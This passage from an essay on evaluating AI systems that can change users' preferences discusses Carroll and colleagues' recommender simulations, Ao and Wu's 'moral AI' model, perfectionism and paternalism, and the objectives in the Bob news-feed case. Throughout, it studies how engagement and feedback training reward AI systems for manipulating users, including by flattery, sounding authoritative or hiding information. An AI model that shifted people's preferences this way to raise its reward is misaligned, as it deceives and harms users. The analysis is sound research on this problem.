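| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised long-horizon recommender scored highest by the preferences users had at each step, but what they watched was worth about zero by the preferences they arrived with. Scoring by preferences at each step differs slightly from scoring the resulting population, which would use users' final preferences, but both reward a recommender for shifting people toward preferences that are easy to satisfy.

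The penalty works as follows. Carroll and colleagues take the value of what a user watched by her current preferences, and subtract its value by some reference preferences that they are willing to treat as safe. A large difference means that she likes what she is getting mainly because her preferences have shifted. They use two references, her initial preferences $u_0$ and the preferences $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ she would have had with random content, which stand in for natural change. With $r$ for the value of a step, the recommender maximises the total over all steps of

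$$r(u_t)-\nu_1\big[r(u_t)-r(u_0)\big]-\nu_2\big[r(u_t)-r(u_t^{\text{rnd}})\big].$$

If both weights are one third, the score is the average of the three values, and Carroll and colleagues weighted the three equally. The penalised recommender therefore still gets credit for satisfying the preferences it has influenced, but preferences it hasn't influenced count for twice as much of its score.

With the penalty, the users of the long-horizon recommender stayed much closer to both references, and the three values added up to about 16 instead of about 6. Some of that gain is to be expected, because the recommender was now training on the same three numbers. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, though engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Penalising the myopic recommender raised all three of its values, but they call its behaviour somewhat arbitrary.

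A real company can't observe preferences, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from what users had seen and chosen, using 10,000 simulated histories of ten steps each. The model needs an assumption about how people choose given what they prefer, but not about how their preferences change. A penalised recommender trained entirely on this model's simulated users reached a total of 15.52 by the true preferences, compared with 3.36 for an unpenalised one. But the model overestimated the manipulative recommender's value by initial preferences, putting it at 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08. A company that used such estimates to approve a new release could miss a harmful shift if it had no better recommender to compare with.

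Carroll and colleagues say they chose a set-up that would reveal the incentive. They put the easy region on the circle themselves and gave the users tastes that the feed could change. The result is good evidence of what this kind of training does when such a region exists and the system can move users there, but it doesn't show how often both conditions hold for real users. They also acknowledge that the penalty will apply to harmless shifts, and that nobody should want a system that tries to keep preferences static.

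Micah Carroll's 2024 paper on changing reward functions addresses whose preferences should serve as the reference, which the penalty leaves open. Tomašev and colleagues, writing in 2026, regard personal assistants as a qualitatively different risk from feeds, because a feed selects from existing items, whereas an assistant writes and explains things itself and may act for its user. In their model, a person uses her assistant with probability $\exp(-\gamma d^2)$, where $d$ is the distance between her values and the assistant's model of them. They don't train the assistant to maximise use, but a company that did would be rewarding it for keeping users' values close to its model of them. The assistant could then make its users easy to please by stopping them from changing.

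### What a defender can reply

A defender of the resulting-population score could count only informed preferences, those people would have if they knew more and thought clearly. Someone who is content with short clips only because she doesn't know what else is available would then not count as fully satisfied. Tomasik, who leans towards this kind of view, gives the example of a boy who wants to be a palaeontologist but grows up to take another job. He suggests that the boy's wish was a prediction about what he would enjoy, and that his underlying preference for doing what makes him happy never changed. If most changes of preference are like this, people's earlier and later informed preferences will rarely conflict.

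Tomasik concedes that different ways of working out what an idealised person would want may give significantly different answers. Somebody has to choose a method, and the company that runs the system has an interest in the choice. The restriction also doesn't cover every case, since Zinke thinks we should sometimes change even ideal preferences.

Requiring people to endorse their new preferences is no safer, because a thorough system would also change what they endorse. The defender could require people to endorse the change in advance, but that makes existing users' preferences decisive again. She could instead require that the process of change respect their autonomy, but then she is no longer scoring by satisfaction alone.

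A different defender might count how people feel instead of their preferences. Tomasik imagines giving everyone the additional preference that 2+2=4. This would raise preference satisfaction, at least on the version of the theory on which any satisfied preference adds value, but it need not make anyone feel better. Counting feelings also avoids the conflict between earlier and later selves, since a feeling counts only when someone has it.

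But this means abandoning the preference-satisfaction theory, and much of the respect for people's choices that made it attractive. A monk who fasts for two weeks for a higher calling may be doing what he most wants while feeling dreadful, and a system that counts only feelings would try to talk him out of it. Designers would also need different data, because people often want things they don't enjoy, and clicks are better evidence of wanting than of liking. And a system could still raise its score by making people easy to please, provided they were really pleased. Alice's assistant, for example, would score well for leaving her happy with her fast food.

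The remaining option is to accept the result. Zinke tells readers who aren't troubled by her machine that this is fine, and that the rest of her paper won't interest them. Such readers can say that the machine seems horrifying only from outside, and that nobody will have a complaint once everyone is plugged in.

It is hard to limit this position to people who already exist. Zinke notes that the total would grow further if the machine also created new people with satisfied preferences, as the total view in population ethics implies. A system could then raise its score by adding people who are easy to satisfy, without doing anything for those already there. The designers would also learn nothing from the score, because people who had been through the machine would be fully satisfied with any system, even one that didn't work.

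## Scoring by how good the resulting preference types are

Someone who has been through Zinke's machine has every preference satisfied, but most of us think it didn't make her better off. One explanation is that her preferences got worse, since she used to care about her friends and now cares about the number of fish in the Amazon. A designer who finds this explanation convincing needs the type score, which gives each preference type a rating $g$.

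Zinke's machine is an extreme case. Ao and Wu's model of the "moral AI" is a milder one, in which people's preferences arguably get worse even though nobody tampers with them.

### How the moral AI loses its users

In Ao and Wu's model, the alternative to the moral AI is an unconstrained AI, which leaves its user free to cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation gives each side 3, and mutual defection gives each side 1. If only one side defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Conditional cooperators get 3 extra units of utility from mutual cooperation, so they value it at 6.

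Suppose first that there is no AI, and that a conditional cooperator expects the stranger to cooperate with probability $q$. She gets $6q$ on average if she cooperates and $5q+(1-q)$ if she defects, so cooperating is worthwhile only if $q$ is at least 1/2. Selfish people always defect, so nobody cooperates unless at least half the population are conditional cooperators.

The moral AI helps because the stranger can see it. A conditional cooperator who meets a moral-AI user knows the user will cooperate, so she prefers to cooperate too (6 rather than 5). A conditional cooperator who adopts the moral AI therefore gains 5 whenever she meets another who hasn't adopted it (6 instead of 1) and loses 1 whenever she meets a selfish person (0 instead of 1). Adopting it makes no difference when she meets another adopter, because she would have cooperated with them anyway.

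In a group of 40 conditional cooperators and 60 selfish people, a 70% adoption rate means that 28 of the conditional cooperators adopt and 12 don't. The possible gain from the 12 (12×5) then equals the possible loss to the 60 selfish people (60×1), so nobody has a reason to switch. If nobody has adopted yet, adopting is worthwhile only when more than one person in six is a conditional cooperator.

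Selfish people never adopt, since they would lose the chance to defect against adopters. They average 2.12, getting 5 from the 28% of strangers who have adopted and 1 from the rest. Adopters get 6 from the 40% who are conditional cooperators and nothing from the rest, averaging 2.4. Conditional cooperators who haven't adopted also average 2.4. The whole population averages about 2.23, compared with 1 without AI.

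Selection does not depend on the extra 3 units, though, so conditional cooperators become less common. As they do, adopting becomes less attractive, and a smaller share of them adopt.

| Conditional cooperators per 100 | Adopters per 100 | Utility of a conditional cooperator | Utility of a selfish person | Average utility | Material payoff of an adopter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 28 | 2.40 | 2.12 | 2.23 | 1.20 |
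| 30 | 16 | 1.80 | 1.64 | 1.69 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 4 | 1.20 | 1.16 | 1.17 | 0.60 |
| 16.7 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

Ao and Wu call the moral AI "self-liquidating". It gets people to cooperate who otherwise wouldn't, and this gives selfish people somebody to exploit.

### Three verdicts on the decline

Ao and Wu don't rank these outcomes by welfare. The scores here come only from applying the three formulas to their numbers, on the assumption that a unit of utility is worth the same to both types. The baseline is the same 100 people without AI, where both types earn the same, so the number of conditional cooperators stays at 40.

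The moral AI starts with a lead of 223 to 100 on both the existing-user score and the resulting-population score. The lead shrinks as conditional cooperators become less common, but nobody ever does worse than 1 on average by the preferences she had at deployment. Even a conditional cooperator who turns selfish does no worse than that, because a defector gets at least 1. Only the type score ever counts against the moral AI. It drops from 40 to about 17 if each conditional cooperator is rated 1 and each selfish person 0.

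The loss of 23 conditional cooperators may not matter, since everybody defects at the end in either case. They might still be valuable as a reserve, because people could cooperate without any AI if the share of conditional cooperators ever rose above half, and a society with 40 is much closer to that than a society with 17. But even then, selfish people would earn more than cooperators, so the share would tend to fall back. And someone who wants cooperators only for the sake of future welfare can get the same result by applying the resulting-population score further into the future. The type score adds something if future welfare is too hard to predict and types are a good guide to it, or if people's willingness to cooperate is good in itself.

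If a designer adds the type score to a welfare score with any weight, however small, and doesn't discount the future, the loss of conditional cooperators eventually outweighs the welfare gain from the moral AI. This is because the loss is permanent while the gain shrinks towards zero. She would therefore withhold a product that makes both types of existing users better off by their own preferences. I think this is the hardest consequence for a defender of the type score to accept.

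The scores also favour different designs. In one of Ao and Wu's extensions, strangers recognise the moral AI only some of the time. If they recognise it half the time, Ao and Wu's formulas give an initial average utility of about 1.56 instead of 2.23, because fewer people adopt the AI and they gain less from it. But the share of conditional cooperators stops falling at one in three instead of one in six. Designers who score by satisfaction should therefore make the AI easy to recognise, while those who score by types have a reason not to.

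### Replacement or imitation

Ao and Wu's mathematics does not settle how one type becomes more common. The standard rule in evolutionary game theory is that a type's share in the next generation is its present share multiplied by its payoff relative to the average:

$$p'=p\,\frac{W}{\overline W}.$$

If we apply this rule to the material payoffs in the example, the share of conditional cooperators drops from 40% to about 29% after one generation and 22% after two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) deliberately leaves open whether the rule describes biological or cultural evolution. People with higher payoffs may have more children who take after them, or they may be copied by others.

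*Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (Fontanari, 2024) gives a new proof that the continuous version of the rule also follows from imitation. Players compare payoffs to decide whether to keep their strategies, and in the limit the randomness disappears. But copying a strategy changes a player's behaviour without necessarily changing her preference type. A woman who starts defecting because her neighbour got rich that way may still wish she lived among people she could trust.

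The difference matters morally. If selfish people replace conditional cooperators over generations, nobody has given up anything she valued. On the person-affecting view, we can't object on behalf of the cooperators who were never born. If people change their minds instead, 23 of the original 40 have lost a willingness to cooperate that they may have been proud of, and we could ask them whether they mind. Some lost it because others exploited them.

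The type score is about 17 in both cases because the formula depends only on how many people have each type, not on who those people are or used to be. Anyone who thinks one case is worse has to appeal to something else, such as people's meta-preferences.

### A right to refuse

Ao and Wu's result depends on people having to deal with whomever they meet. They also consider a version where either person can walk away after seeing the other's AI, in which case both get a fixed payoff between 0 and 3.

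This version has an equilibrium in which everybody adopts the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who hasn't. Selfish people adopt it too, because otherwise nobody would deal with them. Everyone earns 3, so there is no selection against conditional cooperators. If 40 of 100 people are conditional cooperators, their number stays at 40, and average utility is 4.2 by people's own preferences. The moral AI now does much better than no AI on the first two scores and equally well on the type score.

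Unfortunately, there are other equilibria. Suppose walking away has a payoff of 0.5 and only 10 people in 100 are conditional cooperators. The cooperators might all adopt the moral AI and refuse to deal with the selfish people, who all keep the unconstrained one. The cooperators' average payoff is then 0.75, because they mostly walk away, while the selfish people average 0.95, because they mostly deal with one another. So selection can keep reducing the cooperators' share below one in six, where it stopped before.

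A selfish person can always choose the same AI as a conditional cooperator, accept the same deals and defect whenever he is free to, so he never earns less. A right to refuse can therefore stop the decline of conditional cooperators but can't reverse it. Whether it stops the decline depends on what people expect of one another. A designer who cares about preference types should look at both the AI and the rules around it.

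### The case for judging preferences

The type score needs a standard that doesn't depend on what people want. Perfectionism is the philosophical view that such a standard exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007), perfectionists think that some activities and relationships are good in themselves, not because people desire or enjoy them. Some base this on human nature and say, for instance, that developing our capacity to reason is good. Others simply list goods such as friendship and knowledge. Either way, we could rate a preference by whether it leads people towards those goods.

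The best life by this standard may not be the best for the person who leads it, since she may sacrifice some of her own well-being for others. This distinction helps defenders of the type score account for Ao and Wu's adopters. When only 30 people in 100 are conditional cooperators, an adopter earns 0.9 in material terms, less than the 1 she would have earned without AI. A perfectionist can say that she leads a better life than the selfish man who earns 1.64, without claiming that she is better off than he is.

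A more practical argument concerns what holds a society together. In the Conversations with Tyler interview *Cass Sunstein on Liberalism and Rights in the Age of AI*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein says that a flourishing society needs norms of cooperation, charity and mutual support. He worries that liberalism may not maintain the conditions it relies on. The moral AI has a similar problem, because it relies on conditional cooperators but does nothing to renew their supply.

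Theories of rational choice can't supply the standard for judging preferences. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, expected utility theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. A man who wants above all to humiliate his coworkers can have perfectly consistent preferences. If an assistant helps him do it and his coworkers never find out who was responsible, a preference utilitarian must count his satisfaction in full and can object only to the harm to them. Most of us also think there is something wrong with wanting to humiliate them.

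Schools and parents routinely act on judgements about which preferences are good. We want children to leave primary school curious and reasonably kind, even if this makes them harder to please. Scoring a school by how well it served the preferences its pupils arrived with would miss this. So would scoring it by their later satisfaction, since a school could score highly by teaching children to want only sweets and then giving them sweets. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) observe in *Positive Alignment*, a paper on designing AI to help people flourish, that education helps shape people's capacity to think and act for themselves, and that digital platforms now affect people in comparable ways.

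But a school differs from a chatbot in important ways. A five-year-old has few settled preferences to override, her parents usually love her, and voters can remove the people who run the school. An adult who asks a chatbot to improve an email hasn't asked it to shape their preferences. The comparison makes it hard to claim that we should never judge preferences, but it doesn't show that a company may judge them on behalf of its adult users.

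Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that a designer could measure, for example, whether a user moves from impulsive desires to ones she endorses on reflection, or whether she learns to do a task without help. A translation assistant that taught people French would do well on the second measure, even though they would use it less.

### Flourishing as the measure of value

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) could supply the ratings. It proposes what economies should count as valuable once AI can do most intellectual work. Ruan defines a system's value as the difference it makes to people's lasting capability to flourish, compared with what would have happened without it. "Capability" means what people are really able to do and be. Flourishing has physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary dimensions. It also matters who gains and who loses, and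 whether people can refuse, leave and revise their aims.

Ruan argues that the more a system can influence people's preferences, the less we learn about their welfare from seeing those preferences satisfied. Satisfying a preference that a system has induced differs from fulfilling a commitment that someone has made with good information, endorses on reflection and could still revise. A designer could use this distinction to give a low rating to a craving that a user can't get rid of and wishes they didn't have, however often the system satisfies it.

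Ruan evaluates capabilities, not preferences. To score preference types with the theory, a designer would have to ask how each type affects the capabilities of the people who have it and the people around them. In Ao and Wu's example, the extra cooperation would count in the moral AI's favour while it lasted. But Ruan treats trust and social cohesion as assets that make future flourishing possible and that ordinary accounts undervalue. The loss of conditional cooperators could therefore count against the AI, even though people end up earning what they would have earned anyway.

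Ruan also says that the same technology can do good or harm depending on the institutions around it. For example, the same moral AI either wears down cooperative preferences or leaves them unchanged, depending on how people use the right to refuse.

Ruan thinks that large gains in one dimension can't make up for pushing people below a minimum in another. More entertainment, for example, doesn't compensate for coercion. An evaluation therefore mainly produces a profile that shows each dimension and each affected group separately, which is a practical drawback for anyone who wants a single score. Ruan allows a summary number for a particular decision, as long as the minimums are met, but warns against using the theory as a model's reward. Designers could use it to check a finished system or monitor one in use, but they would need something else to train on.

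The theory is also untested. Ruan gives no equations and leaves measurement to later research, including trials comparing people who get an AI system with people who don't. Some of its ideas are unusual for an economic theory, such as a "collective expansion of consciousness", meaning that a society gets better at reflecting, seeing other people's points of view and acting together. It would be hard to agree on how to measure that.

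### The paternalism objection

This approach will sound paternalistic to many people. A paternalist interferes with someone's choices for her own good, and a company that trains its assistant to produce better preferences seems to do that to everyone who uses it.

Ruan replies that scoring by satisfaction isn't neutral either. It favours the preferences people happen to have, including those they formed because they had few options, and whoever shaped those preferences. On this view, we have to choose between value judgements made openly and ones that private companies make without telling anyone. I find this a convincing reply to people who think that leaving out the type score leaves out values. But a company that changes people by accident is still different from one that sets out to change them, and only the second gets better at it with training.

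Laukkonen and colleagues rely on consent. They distinguish guidance that users have authorised, to align their actions with their own higher goals, from goals that somebody else imposes. This seems right, and it covers Alice, who asked her assistant to help her eat better. But an existing-user score that included her meta-preferences would already reward the assistant for helping her. The type score matters mainly when it conflicts with what people want, and in those cases they are unlikely to have consented.

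Another reply is that steering people is acceptable as long as they remain free to ignore it. *Paternalism after behavioral economics* (Sunstein, 2026) contrasts coercive paternalists, who favour mandates and bans, with libertarian paternalists, who prefer warnings, reminders and automatic enrolment. *Liberal AI* (Sunstein, 2026) applies the libertarian approach to "Choice Engines", AI systems that help people overcome poor information and biases while leaving the choice to them. Such a system might steer a shopper away from a fridge that is cheap to buy but expensive to run, while still letting her buy it.

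Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* objects that even a Choice Engine of this kind steers people towards choices they would not have made on their own. That doesn't seem very worrying in the case of the fridge, because the shopper wanted to save money all along and can complain if the advice was bad. It is more worrying if a system changes what she wants, because a right to opt out is of little use if she no longer wants to use it.

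A perfectionist can also count autonomy or self-direction as a good, and Hurka (2021) notes in *Perfectionism* that the theory then favours liberty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that many of the goods on perfectionist lists require self-direction, so we can't force people to achieve them. Often we can only give people better conditions in which to develop. A designer might therefore show people a wider range of music and let them decide what they like.

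The type score as written can't take account of this, because $g(\theta)$ depends only on the preferences a person ends up with. Imagine two women who both love opera. One went with a friend and was overwhelmed by it, while the other's assistant made fun of her old taste in music until she abandoned it. If they now have the same preferences, including a preference for thinking for themselves, they get the same rating. To tell them apart, the designers would also have to rate how each woman came by her preferences.

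### Disagreement about the list

Perfectionists disagree about what belongs on the list. Laukkonen and colleagues contrast Aristotle, for whom flourishing was activity in accordance with virtue, with Confucian traditions that stress harmony and obligation and Buddhist traditions that stress freedom from craving. Choosing one of these views over another could lead to a very different system. A system that gets its users to want less, which also makes them easier to please, does well if $g$ is higher for people who crave less, but badly if $g$ is higher for ambitious people.

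Even a willingness to cooperate is not always good. Conditional cooperators are well suited to fixing prices together, and their customers might be better off if the sellers were more selfish. Whether we should rate conditional cooperators above selfish people depends on what they are likely to cooperate in.

Designers could respond by keeping the list short. *Position* (2026), a paper that opposes aligning AI with aggregated human preferences, proposes competence as the objective, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. It leaves value trade-offs within those limits to pluralism. These standards apply to the AI's conduct, but a designer could write a similarly short list for users' preferences, perhaps covering cruelty and contempt for evidence. Fewer people will object to a shorter list, but it will be useful in fewer cases. It probably wouldn't help the designer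 choose between a system that leaves people fond of documentaries and one that leaves them fond of short clips.

Ruan suggests trying a range of plausible weights to see whether the ranking changes. The moral AI passes this test among people who agree that conditional cooperators are better than selfish people, since any rating that puts them higher, by however little, gives a worse result with the AI than without it. When a ranking does depend on the weights, Ruan would accept that some options can't be ranked. This is compatible with perfectionism, which allows for several kinds of good life that are equal or impossible to compare. (The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve's list of goods, which is meant for comparing welfare across preferences, also depends on agreement about its contents.)

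People who agreed on the list could still disagree about how to combine the ratings. Some perfectionists think that an improvement counts for more the better someone's life already is. Suppose one system leaves a single user at 10 and the other 99 at 1, and another leaves all 100 at 1.4. If we simply add the ratings, the second system scores higher, 140 to 109. If we square each rating first, to give more weight to excellence, the first scores higher, 199 to 196. A designer who squared the ratings would be neglecting 99 users for the sake of one, and the formula may make that hard to notice.

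### Power in the designer's hands

At present, the company that builds the system would choose the ratings. Sunstein (2024), in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI*, warns that self-interested actors might use such systems to exploit people's biases and lack of information. The type score gives them another opportunity, since a company could give a high rating to brand loyalty, or more plausibly to openness to new technology, and then train its assistant to encourage that trait in users.

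The danger exists even when everyone means well. Laukkonen and colleagues, several of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, say that a handful of scientists largely determine the values of the leading models. They believe that any attempt to define the good life centrally will end in paternalism or authoritarianism. They cite China, where the law requires generative AI to align with the "core socialist values" of the Communist Party. A school with eccentric ideas affects a few hundred children a year, and other schools make different mistakes. But more than a billion people use standalone AI systems every month, so a mistake in one company's ratings could push a large part of humanity in the same direction.

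One remedy is to let the public decide. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into AI, asked a demographically representative group of about a thousand people to draft principles for a language model. According to Laukkonen and colleagues, the model trained on those principles showed less bias on several social measures and did equally well on benchmarks. OpenAI consulted a similar number of people worldwide and changed some of its rules for models as a result, but it made the final decisions and rejected some proposals as too risky. These exercises show that public consultation is feasible, but they dealt with how a model should behave. People may find it much harder to agree on what its users should come to want.

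Ruan thinks that the more consequential a system is, the less legitimate it is for its developer alone to define what counts as value. But Ruan concedes that states, experts and majorities can capture the ratings just as companies can. The paper's safeguards include independent measurement, protection for minorities, rights of appeal and rules that expire unless someone renews them.

Laukkonen and colleagues prefer many sets of values to one good set. They imagine a market where users choose a layer of values to add to a general model, and communities that write their own layers and let members leave. For example, a parent might buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity. This would reduce any single company's influence over what people want, but it would give some of that influence to parents and community leaders, whose assistants could shape the preferences of children and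 new members for years. The right to leave protects members who come to dislike the community's values, but an assistant could prevent that dislike from developing.

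## Limiting how a system may change people's preferences

Of the two women who came to love opera, only the one whose assistant mocked her old taste has a grievance, and the type score doesn't reflect it. A designer can protect her by limiting how the assistant may change people, regardless of which outcome scores best. The assistant then couldn't mock her taste, even if she would be happier as an opera lover and even if opera is better than what she used to like.

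### Permissible change and manipulation

Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. They define a preference broadly, as any mental process, conscious or not, that makes a person like or dislike something. People's actions, their abilities and the setting in which they choose all shape their preferences in this sense. Any useful product affects at least one of these, so a ban on changing preferences would rule out almost all useful products.

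They don't give a formal test for which changes are permissible, but discuss several accounts that could supply one. According to the philosopher Ben Colburn, hidden influences are wrong because they leave a person unable to understand why she has a preference. Induced addiction fails this test, while learning passes it. Sunstein calls an influence manipulative if it doesn't engage people's capacity for reflective choice. The economist Richard Thaler objects to "sludge", which includes making it needlessly hard for people to do what is good for them.

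These accounts disagree about ordinary cases. A customer who gives up on a confusing cancellation page knows why she gave up, so the page passes Colburn's test even though it is a textbook case of sludge. Someone who likes a song because she has heard it in shops forty times may not know why she likes it, but few of us would say anyone manipulated her. An account that refers to what is good for people also needs a view of what that is, which brings back the choice between scores.

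How a preference changes is also separate from how much it changes. A doctor who tells a patient that her favourite supplement damages the liver may end a ten-year preference in one minute. A chatbot that flatters a user every day may take a year to shift her politics slightly. Most of us would object only to the chatbot, although it caused the smaller change. The formal proposals mostly limit the amount of change, probably because that is easier to define formally.

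Franklin and colleagues want a person's meta-preferences to help decide which changes are acceptable. Some meta-preferences are about the preferences themselves, as when a man wishes he didn't have racist reactions. Others are about how preferences are changed, as when a woman wants to get over her fear of dogs but doesn't want anyone to hypnotise her.

Franklin and colleagues point out that asking what a person would want if they were calm, fully informed and unhurried still relies on meta-preferences, and that some people feel their true preferences emerge when they are emotional. They add that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. For example, Alice's vague wish to be the sort of person who enjoys salad doesn't by itself entitle her assistant to refuse her a burger.

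### Bob and his news feed

To compare rules for such cases, we need a model in which the AI can change the person. Carroll and colleagues call theirs, from 2024, a Dynamic Reward Markov decision process:

$$\langle S,\Theta,A,T,\{R_\theta\}\rangle$$

Here $S$, $A$ and $\Theta$ are the sets of possible states of the world, actions by the AI and mental conditions of the person, and each condition $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, as before. The transition function

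$$T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

gives the probability of the next state of the world together with the person's next condition. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an action affects only the world. Here it can also affect which reward function the person has.

In the main example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist. If it leaves him alone, he returns to his natural condition. Suppose the AI makes this choice once a day, and Bob values the two actions as follows.

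| | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Bob the conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob never wants to see this material, even on days when he would be a conspiracy theorist, and the conspiracy theorist always wants to see it, even on days when he would have stopped being one.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI in this position could have. The table applies each objective to two cases that start with natural Bob. In one, the AI leaves him alone for ten days, and in the other, it shows him conspiracy theories for ten days.

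| Objective | Whose preferences judge each day | Leave alone | Show theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Those Bob starts with | 100 | −1,000 |
| Final reward | Those he ends with | 100 | 1,000 |
| Real-time reward | Those he has that day | 100 | 800 |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had that day without the AI | 100 | −1,000 |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those he has that day, but the AI may not alter how his preferences develop | 100 | Ruled out |
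| Myopic reward | Those he has that day, ignoring all later days | 10 (day 1) | −100 (day 1) |
| Privileged reward, natural Bob chosen | A fixed set that somebody has chosen | 100 | −1,000 |
| Privileged reward, theorist chosen | A fixed set that somebody has chosen | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| ParetoUD | Every set he could come to have, each with a veto | Passes | Ruled out |

The objectives that mention what would have happened without the AI depend on a policy of doing nothing, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$. Natural shifts reward weights each reward function by how likely Bob would have been to have it under that policy:

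$$\sum_t\sum_\theta P(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})\,R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

Constrained real-time reward adds up the values Bob gives each day at the time, but considers only policies $\pi$ with

$$P(\theta_0,\ldots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi)=P(\theta_0,\ldots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi_{\text{noop}}),$$

where $H$ is the number of steps. The AI therefore has to leave the whole course of his preferences as it would have been. ParetoUD allows influence, provided that no version of Bob thinks it leaves things worse than doing nothing would. If $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the total value of a policy by reward function $\theta$, the condition is

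$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every }\theta\in\Theta.$$

Among the policies that meet this requirement, the AI must pick one that it can't improve for one version of Bob without making things worse for another.

Initial reward corresponds to the existing-user score, and final reward to the resulting-population score. Natural shifts reward relaxes the existing-user score by letting Bob develop as he would have anyway, and myopic reward amounts to an existing-user score that the designers take again at every step. Real-time reward is closer to the resulting-population score, but it counts each version of Bob's preferences only while he holds them. The constrained form does the same but forbids the AI to choose which version comes next. Privileged reward matches neither score. ParetoUD counts the preferences of the existing Bob and of every Bob who might exist.

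Some of these objectives are close to what companies already use. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning roughly maximise real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback resembles maximising final reward, since people judge an answer after reading it. A model can then get a higher reward by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

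One could defend real-time reward by arguing that if Bob really minded becoming a conspiracy theorist, he would have given it a much lower value. Over ten days, natural Bob would have to value the first day below −800 to keep the AI away. But the conspiracy theorist could respond by raising his own values, and natural Bob could lower his again. Carroll and colleagues see no natural stopping point.

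### Where the objectives fail

Initial reward works well for natural Bob. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designers learn his preferences, initial reward leads the AI to keep him that way. If he recovered, the AI would try to make him a conspiracy theorist again.

An objective that gives no credit for changing someone's preferences can still reward an action that changes them as a side effect. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. His AI assistant can motivate him to become one, but once he is a poet, he will hate it. According to his initial preferences, the assistant should make him a poet and keep him at it for as long as possible. Natural shifts reward, which uses the preferences he would have had without the AI, gives the same answer because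 he would have kept his ambition.

Under both constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD, the system leaves Bob and the would-be poet alone. Diana's case is harder. She is tired and scrolling on the couch, and her AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or do nothing. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once she has some energy, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired.

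Diana's numbers are exactly the same as Bob's, with nudges in place of conspiracy theories, so any objective that uses only the numbers must treat them alike. If we think the AI should nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, none of the eight objectives can give both answers unless somebody tells it which case is which. Not everyone will agree, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that Diana, who is tired, may have a right to some peace. But the example shows that the right answer may depend on facts that no reward function contains.

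ParetoUD also gives a veto to preferences that a person would have only if the AI treated her badly. This is because $\Theta$ includes every condition the AI could bring about by any policy, however awful. Suppose a maths tutor could bully a pupil into despising mathematics. The preferences she would then have can stop the tutor from teaching her now, even if it never bullies her. There is some sense in making a more persuasive system more cautious, but here the rule blocks useful teaching merely because the tutor is capable of harm.

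In another case, ParetoUD is too permissive. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. An AI can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. Every version of Charlie would rather he drank two units than one, so ParetoUD permits the AI to frighten him. But his valuation of his day drops from −1 to −5, because he now worries about water and still misses his target. ParetoUD doesn't count this loss because it compares policies by the same reward function and never compares being calm with being anxious. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess.

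They conclude that each of the eight objectives either permits undesirable influence or is so risk-averse that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy. Their examples are tiny and use invented numbers, so they show that these failures can happen but not how often. Knowing people's preferences better wouldn't prevent these failures, because the model already assumes that the designers know every reward function and how it changes.

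They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends whose preferences change, even without a theory of how to do it. If a system can do nothing that all versions of a person would accept, they suggest asking whether anyone should build it.

### How far ahead the system plans

A designer could also try to limit influence by making the system plan over a shorter period. With real-time reward, showing Bob conspiracy theories for $H$ days is worth $100H-200$, and leaving him alone is worth $10H$. An AI that plans over one or two days leaves him alone, but one that plans over three or more turns him into a conspiracy theorist on the first day.

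Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for models with two reward functions, where the person can't change back. If the AI can get more reward per step in the long run by changing the person than by not changing her, a real-time objective will lead it to change her once the planning horizon is long enough. A short horizon also rules out plans that take many steps, which stops the AI from wearing down someone's resistance over many steps but also from teaching her a difficult subject.

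But a short horizon can make other kinds of influence worse. Clickbait gets more clicks at first but later leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations. A system that looks only one step ahead always chooses clickbait, while one that looks further ahead accounts for the lost trust. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A short horizon also doesn't help if the objective itself is at fault. With final reward, the AI manipulates Bob even if it plans for a single day, because the conspiracy theorist it creates values that day at 100, while natural Bob would have valued his at 10.

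### A budget for influence

A more direct approach is to allow a certain amount of influence and no more. *Constructive Alignment* calls this "bounded influence". The designers choose a baseline policy $\pi_0$ and compare what a person is like, on average, under the system's policy $\pi$ with what she would have been like under the baseline:

$$\Delta(t)=d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big).$$

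The function $d$ measures the distance between two sets of preferences. The system must keep the total distance within a budget $B$ and the distance at each step within a maximum $\delta_{\max}$:

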